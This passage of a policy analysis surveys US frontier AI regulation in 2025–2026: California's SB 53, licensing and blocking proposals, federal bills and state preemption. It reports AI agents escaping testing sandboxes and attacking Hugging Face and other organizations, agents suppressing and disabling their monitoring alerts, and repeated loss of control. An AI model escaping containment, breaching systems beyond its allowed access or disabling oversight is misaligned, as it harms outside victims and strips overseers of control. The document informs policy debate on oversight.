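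The record in 2026 supports only part of that reply. Publication let outsiders see companies weaken their safety promises, but it didn't stop the companies from weakening them. In February Anthropic adopted a new version of its safety policy that dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause if they approached certain red lines, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

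Disclosure rules still leave a company to test its own work. Defenders of disclosure point to outside evaluators, whistleblowers and the penalty for false statements, but none of these helps much if the company honestly reports the results of weak tests or its own monitoring misses something. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that METR told Congress many companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they are testing, or on written instructions to those models. Compulsory audits, which Winter and Bullock want, would be a better answer. Winter and Bullock say some leading companies have asked for them.

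A report after an irreversible harm comes too late, but companies publish their plans and test summaries before any accident, and a report on a small accident can prevent a large one. Preventing large accidents this way depends on companies reporting near misses, which Kolt and colleagues wanted but SB 53 mostly doesn't require.

Dangerous abilities raise the same difficulty. Winter and Bullock cite Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. They think a company could probably have legally released a similar model without warning. Only a check before release would help against a harm that spreads as fast as an engineered pandemic, and only if the tests were good enough to find the danger.

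**Internal use may escape reporting.** Large developers send the state regular summaries, which answer part of this objection. Outsiders can't tell how much, because the statute, as published on Counsel Stack, limits access to officials with "a specific need to know". The state's first anonymized incident report is due by January 2027, and the attorney general will start publishing a similar report on whistleblower disclosures, according to the National Law Review. Until then, nobody outside a few government offices can judge whether companies are reporting honestly.

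### The first alleged breach

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February. As a precaution, OpenAI treated it as having "High" cyber ability under its own safety plan, the first of its models to be treated this way. Nolan (2026) reported five days later that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments, and so possibly the law. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance".

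The dispute was partly about how clear OpenAI's rules were. The group argued that even if they were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before releasing the model. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Fortune (2026) that a violation would be especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of companies: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

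Publication let a small non-profit compare OpenAI's conduct with the company's plan within days. Enforcing the plan was harder. If the wording allowed two readings, OpenAI could defend the one it had followed, and no official had approved the text beforehand. The attorney general's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing state law, but when it sued OpenAI nine months later, the case was about other events.

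### What happened when the agents got out

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off, when the agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during its own tests. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

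| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When the company knew | When it told authorities | When it told the public | Did SB 53 require a report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Date unclear; OpenAI says it contacted law enforcement | 21 July | No |
| Anthropic's models and three organizations | During tests that began in April | By 30 July | Unclear | 30 July | No |
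| OpenAI's agents and US government websites | Over the summer | By 25 September | Date unclear; OpenAI says it notified affected organizations | By 25 September | Probably not, since nobody reported injuries |

The first two dates for Hugging Face come from OpenAI's technical report on the attack, published in August, and the date of the announcement comes from Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI therefore told the public about a day after it connected its agents to the attack. If SB 53 had applied, the company would have had until 4 August to tell the state. If New York's 72-hour limit had been in force, it would have expired on 23 July.

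The main delay was in noticing the attack. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escaped agents for weeks. Because SB 53's deadline runs from discovery, a company that monitors its models badly has less to report. Anthropic may also have been slow to notice, which would explain the months between its earliest tests and its announcement, or it may have known and waited. A shorter deadline would help only if it had known.

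The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that none of that summer's breakouts triggered California's law. KQED adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. That is a little too broad, because the exclusion covers only tests designed to provoke deception. OpenAI was testing hacking skill, so a lawyer might argue that any deception during the escape still counted under the law if it also met the condition about increased risk.

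A closer case came in early October, when OpenAI said, according to the Associated Press, that it had found that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That sounds much like the deception category. The public would not know whether OpenAI had filed a report with the Office of Emergency Services or decided that none was needed.

Senator Wiener told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported on 9 September that he considered the law's failure to cover the hack a mistake.

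Other incidents would probably also have fallen below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe, even if a government would very much want to know about them. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed with three other non-profits against five AI companies, lists an attempt to hack a university's digital library, unauthorized access to an Australian government health database, and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The non-profits also allege, based on press reports, that companies were investigating first dozens, then thousands, of events in which models acted without human control. These events may vary greatly in seriousness.

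The incidents do support one claim made for disclosure, that it builds the case for further rules. In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. Nathan Calvin, now at Encode, said it helped that OpenAI was saying a model can be dangerous before release, because the idea was still new to policymakers. But the law had not required the disclosures that changed the debate. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI had linked it to its own agents, and a less prominent victim might have said nothing.

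### What the attorney general learned by asking

State officials soon wanted more information than OpenAI had published. Pennsylvania's attorney general joined other attorneys general in demanding details about the July incident (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI around the end of that month. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at the company.

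California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office says OpenAI admitted to his staff that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta also alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had published detailed technical and independent reports, that it was cooperating with Bonta's office, and that he was singling it out over a problem every major AI company had found. No court has ruled on the allegations.

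If the figure of 80 is right, the attorney general learned more by asking questions than the public had learned from ten months of compulsory disclosure. Investigators can ask about incidents that a statute doesn't define, and they can follow up when an answer is incomplete. But Bonta began asking only after a highly visible attack, and a company with good lawyers can dispute a subpoena for months. A regular duty to report loss of control to officials who understood it would have produced the information sooner. This supports Winter and Bullock's preference for detailed confidential reporting over publication alone.

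The heading of Bonta's complaint lists California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. Those two laws are much older, and unlike SB 53, they give him a chance at a court order making OpenAI change how it tests its models. He also wants the company to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky.

Disclosure may still help his case, much of which rests on the claim that OpenAI assured the public its tests were secure and closely monitored while it was breaking its own policies. The more a company publishes about its safety practices, the more statements a court can compare with what it did.

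### Would a license have prevented the attack?

A license required only for release would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not released the model involved. The attack began inside the company's research network and then spread outside. The agents escaped during a test for dangerous abilities, a kind of test that the licensing proposals of 2023 would have made compulsory. More testing with poor containment could have led to more escapes.

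A license for development might have done better. An inspector enforcing the security conditions proposed by Smith and by Anderljung and colleagues could have examined OpenAI's test environment in advance. But the inspector probably would not have found a weakness that the company's own engineers had missed, particularly if they worked for a new agency competing with OpenAI for staff.

Licensing would have had a clearer advantage after the attack. An authority that could suspend a license could have ordered OpenAI to stop similar tests until the company explained what had gone wrong and showed that it had fixed the problem. In August OpenAI began a two-week pause in part of its training on models intended for release, and it says it restarted its largest planned run on 28 August. The company decided what to pause and when to resume without needing any official's approval.

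## What happened to the stronger proposals?

While disclosure laws were passing in 2025, a smaller group kept asking for official control over which AI models companies could build or release. They gained allies in 2026, after AI agents escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. Members of Congress from both parties proposed ways for the government to stop a dangerous model, and Anthropic did too in October. None of the federal proposals had become law by the start of December 2026.

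### The holdouts of 2025

Hawley and Blumenthal, the senators who had proposed a licensing regime in 2023, introduced a new bill on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would cover anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. These developers would have to join a testing program at the Energy Department and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that released a model without complying would owe at least $1 million a day, whereas SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

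The department would run classified tests for problems such as loss of control and "scheming", which the bill defines as deceiving human designers or operators. The developer would receive a report on the risks, but the bill sets no passing grade, so a developer that had cooperated fully could release a model that had done badly. The bill doesn't define "participate", so officials might insist that a developer finish every test before release. Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that tracks security legislation, pointed out in its *Review* (2025) that the bill gives the department no regulatory powers and no new money. It still called the result a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would be certain to become an active one.

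Licensing appears only as a possible later step. Within 360 days the department would have to send Congress a plan recommending standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, based on the test results. It would also draw up options for managing superintelligence (AI that surpasses people in most kinds of thinking), including nationalization. Two years earlier, Hawley and Blumenthal had wanted Congress to start with licenses. By 2025 even they proposed gathering evidence first, though developers would have had to cooperate with the tests before releasing their systems.

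Outside Congress, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, kept licensing and added a ban. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that governments should stop companies from building superintelligence, or AI that is at once highly capable, general and autonomous. He first posted the essay in November 2023 and was still revising it in March 2025. The chapter on policy, Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, proposes four measures:

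- developers would report the compute used for every model above 10^25 operations
- nobody could put more than 10^27 operations into a model, ten times SB 53's threshold, or run one above a set speed
- developers of the most dangerous kind of system would be liable for harm even if they had been careful
- developers would need licenses, with conditions that grew stricter as a system's abilities increased

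Keep the Future Human sets out the licensing tiers in an appendix. Aguirre classes GPT-4 as strong in generality but not in autonomy or expert ability. Its developer would need no permission to train it, though officials might require a safety case before release, depending on the use. A system strong in two of the three properties would need registration before training, then outside audits and a safety case approved by officials before release. For a system strong in all three, officials would have to approve the safety plan before training began. Nobody could train a model above the compute cap until an international agreement lifted the limit.

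Kapoor and Narayanan had objected that enforcing licenses would eventually require draconian surveillance. Aguirre's answer is to control advanced chips, which only a few companies make. Those companies could design the chips to stop working unless a regulator keeps renewing its permission. He thinks the regulator would need only usage data, not access to the models. But he concedes that as hardware improves, the system would have to cover smaller and smaller clusters, and perhaps single chips, and that better algorithms might force the cap down. Kapoor and Narayanan described much the same trend, so his plan makes enforcement easier for some years without removing their objection.

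He also takes the critique about concentrated power seriously. In Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, he argues that AGI would itself concentrate power in companies, in governments or in the AI systems, so his first remedy is to prevent it. He doubts that open models would help much, because people can strip out their safeguards, and because open-source operating systems haven't ended the dominance of Microsoft, Apple and Google. He would rather have publicly owned AI and assistants with a legal duty of loyalty to their users. These proposals address the worry about companies better than the worry about the state, because an agency that could switch off advanced chips remotely would hold even more power than the licensing board Howard feared.

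The Future of Life Institute drew much wider support for a simpler demand in October 2025, when it published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Hinton and Bengio signed it. The statement specifies no agency, compute threshold or penalty, so it leaves open what a law would require. The lack of detail probably made it easier for people with very different politics to sign. Campaigners such as PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want governments to halt the most advanced development by international agreement. All of these demands are moratoriums on the ladder of instruments.

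### The White House and the House, February to July 2026

HB 286, a disclosure bill written by Utah state representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026, the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the state Senate.

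In March the White House published its own plan for federal legislation. It asked Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and opposed creating any new federal body to write rules for AI (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*).

President Trump's executive order of 2 June told agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give officials access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk reports that the order explicitly says the framework does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The framework therefore belongs on the lowest rung of the ladder, with voluntary commitments.

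Yet that same month the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Congress had passed no AI law that set out when officials could do this or how a company could appeal. People who feared that licensing would give the state too much power had to consider that it could already suspend models without licensing.

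Two days after Trump's order, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of their Great American AI Act. It would require the largest developers to publish safety plans, as SB 53 does, and also to hire licensed independent auditors every six months. The auditors would have full access to a company's records, staff and systems (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would oversee the system with $300 million over three years. In return, states would lose, for three years, the power to regulate how developers build models.

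The draft calls for audits, so it goes a step further than the state disclosure laws. The auditors would check whether a company had followed its own plan, so a weak plan could still pass.

Few people outside the industry liked the bargain. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two technology trade groups as supporters, and the AFL-CIO union federation and the consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge as critics. The leaders of the House Democrats' commission on AI said the proposal "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Two of the commission's founders and leaders, Ted Lieu of California and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, later introduced stronger bills of their own. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little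 about the dangers of advanced AI.

Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into separate bills. Eleven of them cleared the House Science Committee in July, but by mid-September none had reached the House floor, Saxena reports. Obernolte and Trahan put the safety rules into the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced on 23 July.

The FRONTIER Act would go beyond checking whether a company follows its own plan. It would hold both AI companies and the private organizations that verify their work to one public standard, the "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", according to Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this kind of verification. The government would license the verifiers, not the models, and could revoke a license if a verifier's work proved inadequate. Developers' duties would vary with their size and include risk-management plans, audits and incident reports (Ripon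 Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

Government could also step in when a model posed a catastrophic risk, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Fathom supported the bill but wanted officials to be able to push companies to fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". If so, the main protection before a release would be the verifier's judgment. Competition between verifiers could improve their methods, but it could also reward the most lenient ones, a familiar complaint about the agencies that rate bonds for the companies that issue them. The bill's main safeguard against this is the threat of losing a license, which would work only if officials could tell a lenient verifier from a good one before something went wrong.

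Some states were also moving toward outside checks. Illinois's frontier safety law, SB 315, adds them to disclosure requirements like those California and New York already had. The version of California's SB 813 that Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025 would have let private bodies designated by the attorney general certify a model, which would have helped its developer defend against lawsuits. Unlike a license, certification would have been voluntary. In September 2026, Newsom also ordered officials to speed up a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

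Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, two days after OpenAI said its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and to report serious incidents to the Homeland Security Department within 15 days. After consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials, Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day in penalties. Officials would use this power to block systems mainly after release.

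The bill would probably not have covered the attack that prompted it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing and systems offered to other people, whereas OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of an unreleased model. A system must also have cost more than $100 million in computing to train and have earned its operator at least $500 million the year before. A new model has no earnings from the previous year, so the shutdown power apparently would not apply at launch, when officials would know least about the model.

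### The autumn proposals

By September, Senate leaders were discussing something close to SB 1047 with a federal blocking power added. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would give companies a duty of care to design products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge a block in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) takes these terms from a Reuters report that relied on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. The negotiators had not published any text and were still arguing over how much power the government should have and who should run the tests.

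On 16 September twenty organizations and five individuals wrote to the Senate about what such a bill should contain. ARI (2026), the group Americans for Responsible Innovation, published the letter and signed it alongside the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and the Future of Life Institute. They made three demands:

- the government, and not the companies, should set binding safety standards for advanced AI
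- independent audits and evaluations should be compulsory
- federal law should set a minimum that states could exceed

They argued that companies had not been fully open about incidents in which the companies lost control of unreleased models, and that voluntary transparency would remain inadequate without binding federal standards.

Several signatories had helped build the disclosure approach. Encode and the Secure AI Project had co-sponsored SB 53. Kokotajlo, who had proposed the four transparency measures with Ball, signed, as did Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly. Malo Bourgon of MIRI, which wants a halt, also signed. This is consistent with MIRI's position because the letter calls its demands the minimum that a federal framework should meet.

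The signatories want more examination of models before deployment, but they don't use the word "licensing" or say that a release should wait for an official's approval. Their proposal is stronger than a duty of care in one way, because officials would specify the required level of safety in advance instead of leaving a court to decide later what was reasonable. It most resembles the supervisory authority that Anderljung and colleagues described in 2023 as a step between voluntary certification and licensing. A Senate bill could meet all three demands with or without requiring licenses.

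Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, asked for much more a week later. In March, Sanders had already introduced a bill to stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passed AI safeguards (U.S. Senate, 2026). According to its official summary, the new bill would permanently ban superintelligence, and would pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet department had written rules and set up a process for reviewing models (Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*).

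After the pause, every advanced model would need federal approval before release. Scripps News reports that the bill would also require each developer to obtain a federal charter and open its premises, employees and systems to inspection. Anyone who tried to get around the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company could lose its charter and have to surrender its technology for destruction. This is the strictest form of licensing, because officials would approve both the company and the model. It goes well beyond what Altman proposed to Kennedy in 2023.

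Researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. Its weakest point is the definition of superintelligence. The bill's summary counts any system that can "match or exceed" people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. An AI system that equaled most people at most office work might count under that wording, although Casar told reporters, "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT." Opponents could reasonably say the ban might cover products that companies already sell or expect to sell soon.

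Some people openly called for licensing that autumn. An October opinion piece in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, argued that Congress should not let Anthropic or any other frontier developer sell shares to the public without a federal license. The license would require independent evaluation before deployment, power to pause training or deployment, and insurance scaled to the possible harm. The piece's main argument was that courts and insurers can compensate people after a chemical plant explodes, but nobody can pay for a catastrophe that kills everyone, so the law has to act first. The same reasoning made licensing attractive in 2023. The piece also warned that a license must not become "a lever for any administration to extract favors", which is close to the objection Winter and Bullock had raised.

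The article dismisses the voluntary, unenforceable commitment that six AI and chip companies had signed at the White House on 29 September.

In mid-October Politico reported that Anthropic was showing lawmakers its own draft bill. According to CNA, the bill would have independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, periodically examine a company and its frontier models. The company could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have 72 hours to tell the department, which could ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model.

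The conditions for suspension are narrow. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. The casualty and damage thresholds match SB 53's definition of a catastrophe, but in SB 53 they determine what a company must report on, whereas Anthropic would use them to limit when a court can intervene.

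This was a change for Anthropic. It had disliked SB 1047's injunctions in August 2024, and the core principles it published in July 2025 gave nobody the power to stop a release. Now it was proposing a court order itself, though under tighter conditions. The draft would also forbid any other federal department, agency or officer to suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The government had forced Anthropic to suspend models that June, so the bill might leave the government with less practical power over the company than it had already used. The same clause would protect every other developer from an official with a grudge, which is a reason to take the clause seriously whatever Anthropic's motives.

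Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading companies had done, but he considered it "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act.

Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model, and information about its training and tests, before first releasing it and before releasing a substantially modified version. MeriTalk reports that the NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The agency would have 30 days for its review and could take another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could release the model if the government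 missed its deadline. Gottheimer argued that outside testing organizations are useful but don't have the capacity or security clearances to replace a government review.

### Who has to act before a release?

A license requirement keeps a model unreleased until officials approve it, whereas a blocking power lets the developer release it unless officials intervene. The table shows whether, under each proposal, a developer that has met all the law's requirements could release its model if officials did nothing.

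| Proposal | Place on the ladder | What must happen before release | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | Compulsory testing, between disclosure and blocking power | The developer joins the program and supplies what officials request | The release can probably go ahead |
| Executive order, 2 June 2026 | Voluntary commitment | Nothing | The release goes ahead |
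| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Disclosure and third-party audit | The developer publishes its risk assessment | The release goes ahead |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Third-party audit, with power to step in over catastrophic risk | The developer meets its disclosure and risk-management duties | The release goes ahead |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Blocking power, mainly after release | The developer keeps a way to shut the system down | The release goes ahead |
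| Senate draft, September 2026 | Duty of care and blocking power | The developer designs the product to prevent catastrophic risks | The release goes ahead |
| Coalition letter, September 2026 | Government standards and compulsory audits | The developer meets the standards | The letter leaves this open |
| Sanders-Casar bill, September 2026 | Moratorium, then licensing | Officials write rules and approve the model | The release stays blocked |
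| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Third-party audit, with blocking power through a court | The developer tests the model and discloses the findings | The release goes ahead |
| American AI Security Act, November 2026 | Review before release, with a deadline | The NSA reviews the model and the developer follows its recommendations | The release goes ahead once the deadline passes |

Only the Sanders-Casar bill, Aguirre's upper tiers and the Common Dreams opinion writer's proposal would require a license in the strict sense. The American AI Security Act is the next closest. During its review, as under a license, the developer has to wait and may have to change the model, but the review has a deadline, so officials cannot block a release by failing to act. Similarly, under American merger law, companies notify the government of a large deal and can usually complete it if officials don't object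 in time.

The deadline addresses one old objection to licensing, that a slow agency could ruin a small company with a single product. But it makes the safeguard depend on whether the agency has enough staff. If four developers each submitted a substantial update in the same month, the NSA would have at most 60 days to examine all four, and any update it hadn't finished reviewing would be released. The NSA would also focus on weapons and cyberattacks, so a model that tended to hide its actions from its developer but wasn't unusually good at hacking might pass.

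The drafts also differ in who has to go to court when the government wants to block a model. Under the Senate draft, the government could block the model and the company would have to sue, so the model would presumably stay off the market in the meantime. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge first, and the company could keep selling the model until the judge ruled. This difference could matter more than the wording of the harm threshold if a dangerous model can cause harm within days.

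If tests suggested, but did not establish, that a model could help a person with modest training make a pathogen, an evaluator under the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's draft would probably hesitate to call the risk imminent, and the company could release the model. Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA could spend a month or two repeating the tests and could require better filters. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, the company could not release the model until officials were satisfied, even if that took a year.

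### The elections and the fight over state laws

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. More than half the voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. The poll is weak evidence of demand for licenses because it grouped AI with data centers, and a voter angry about a data center's water or electricity use may have no view on frontier models.

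Several sponsors of the stronger bills gained influence. House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus on 18 November, and he said Congress could pass the AI Kill Switch Act before its term ended. He was also drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure. Moran, his Republican co-sponsor, became a leader of a new cross-party AI safety caucus of more than two dozen members. Sanders and Casar had said their proposed ban on AI superintelligence should be a top Democratic priority if the party won (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). Lau and colleagues report that party leaders had not yet agreed whether to set up a special committee on AI, partly because future committee chairs wanted to keep their own authority over AI.

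The most definite change after the elections was to the FRONTIER Act's preemption of state law. As introduced, section 9(b) would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about risks, third-party audits and incident reporting. These areas cover most of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act require. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would instead make the federal law a minimum and let states keep more protective laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that she had not released the full text. Lau and colleagues say that Trahan was also considering wider incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not signed on, and she might go ahead without him.

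By then, the White House wanted Congress to override state laws and set a light national standard. Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". Its October draft would override some state laws, including California's, in exchange for federal duties and a narrow blocking power. The Senate negotiators' draft would also override state laws. The September coalition, Lieu and now Trahan wanted a federal minimum that states could exceed.

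Industry groups say a floor would leave companies with fifty sets of rules. The trade group CCIA estimated in 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumption that state laws slow adoption. In June, 203 state legislators from 42 states, including Fiefia, warned that the tech industry would "almost certainly weaponize" even a three-year freeze in court.

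A floor also needs a way to decide which law is more protective. Suppose Congress required incident reports within 72 hours but did not protect whistleblowers, while California kept its 15-day deadline and its protections for safety staff. A judge could compare the laws as wholes or provision by provision, and the two methods might give different answers. Trahan's outline leaves several questions open, including who would decide, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

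The administration has also tried to weaken state laws without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, it created a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override state laws that conflict with them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has that authority.

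Any bill the new Congress passes will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto, and Democrats don't hold two-thirds of either chamber. A bill would also normally need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, four more than Democrats have. The day before Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly, "We will only encourage superintelligence."

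## Was the shift a concession, a tactical retreat or a change of belief?

By the autumn of 2026, several groups that had helped to pass disclosure laws were asking for binding safety standards. They may have settled for disclosure as a concession, as a tactical retreat or because their beliefs had changed, and the reason determines whether they were now returning to an old aim or adopting a new one.

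In a concession, an advocate accepts that critics had a point and gives something up in response. In a tactical retreat, the advocate still wants the stronger law but asks for a weaker one because the stronger one cannot pass. In a change of belief, the advocate comes to think the weaker law is better, whether or not the stronger one could pass.

| | Concession | Tactical retreat | Change of belief |
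|---|---|---|---|
| What the advocate says about the old proposal | The critics were right about part of it | It could not pass | It would not have worked, or would have done harm |
| When the change starts | After the criticism | After a defeat, or when one looks certain | Often before any defeat |
| What happens when politics improve | The part given up stays out | The old demand comes back | The old demand stays out |

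A return to demanding strict rules in 2026 is poor evidence that the earlier shift was a tactical retreat, because AI agents had by then broken into other organizations' computers, which gave advocates a new argument for strict rules and a better chance of passing them. Someone who had sincerely given up on strict rules could have signed the coalition letter that September, and so could someone who had been waiting for a better chance to pass them. What people said before July 2026 is therefore better evidence.

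People also make public statements to persuade. Advocates making a tactical retreat will praise the weaker law on its merits, as they would if they had changed their minds, because telling a governor that a bill is merely the best they can get is a poor argument for it. Legislators have reason to claim that they listened to critics, whether or not the critics convinced them. A statement is stronger evidence of what the speaker believes if it went against the speaker's interests or was made before either side had lost.

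The timing is hard to interpret because advocates gave up two policies at different times. Interest in licensing had faded by early 2024, before Congress had voted on any licensing bill. Advocates gave up the duty of care only after Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. An advocate could have changed her mind about licensing and later made a tactical retreat on the duty of care.

A movement can also change its demands without anyone in it changing their mind, if the people with the strictest views run out of money or influence and others become prominent. The only way to check for this is to follow the same people over time.

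### Toner and Kokotajlo

Helen Toner objects to licensing on its merits, but it is not clear that her view ever changed. She co-organized the August 2023 workshops that judged licensing unworkable, more than a year before the veto, and says the conclusion didn't surprise her. She treats licensing as one symptom of a broader habit among safety advocates, who often ask each other for a "theory of victory", a story about how AI development ends well. She says the vast majority of the answers she has heard involve a single project building AGI, and usually leave what happens next for later. Her essay doesn't argue that licensing lacked votes, and her objection would apply even if Congress were eager to pass a licensing law.

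Her account of other people's views is less reliable. She writes of "increasing consensus" that massive top-down control could go very badly, but she also says she is glad that the discussion has shifted, which may make her quick to see a shift. She dates the growing interest to the "past year or two" before May 2025, a period that includes the veto and Trump's return to office, so we can't tell from her dates whether her colleagues had changed their minds or were adjusting to defeat.

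Daniel Kokotajlo changed his mind about openness, though not about every question. By mid-2024, before the veto, he was circulating an argument against secret AGI projects in which he admitted that he had once opposed openness and had underrated the danger of concentrated power. This is good evidence of a change of belief, because he had no defeat to explain away and was admitting a mistake to people who had shared it.

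But he never said that he had stopped wanting binding rules. He and Dean Ball argued for transparency in TIME on principle, because it had smaller downsides, and on political grounds, because it had wider support. He hoped that stronger rules would follow. When he signed the September 2026 letter asking for binding standards, he was doing what he had said he would do, so the attacks that summer can't fully explain why he signed. On regulation, his support for disclosure was a tactical retreat that he had announced in advance.

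### Wiener

Scott Wiener never asked for licensing, so he moved only from a duty of care to disclosure. While promoting SB 1047, he told an interviewer that some people, including chief executives, wanted a license requirement and that he had rejected the idea. He had also rejected strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was careful.

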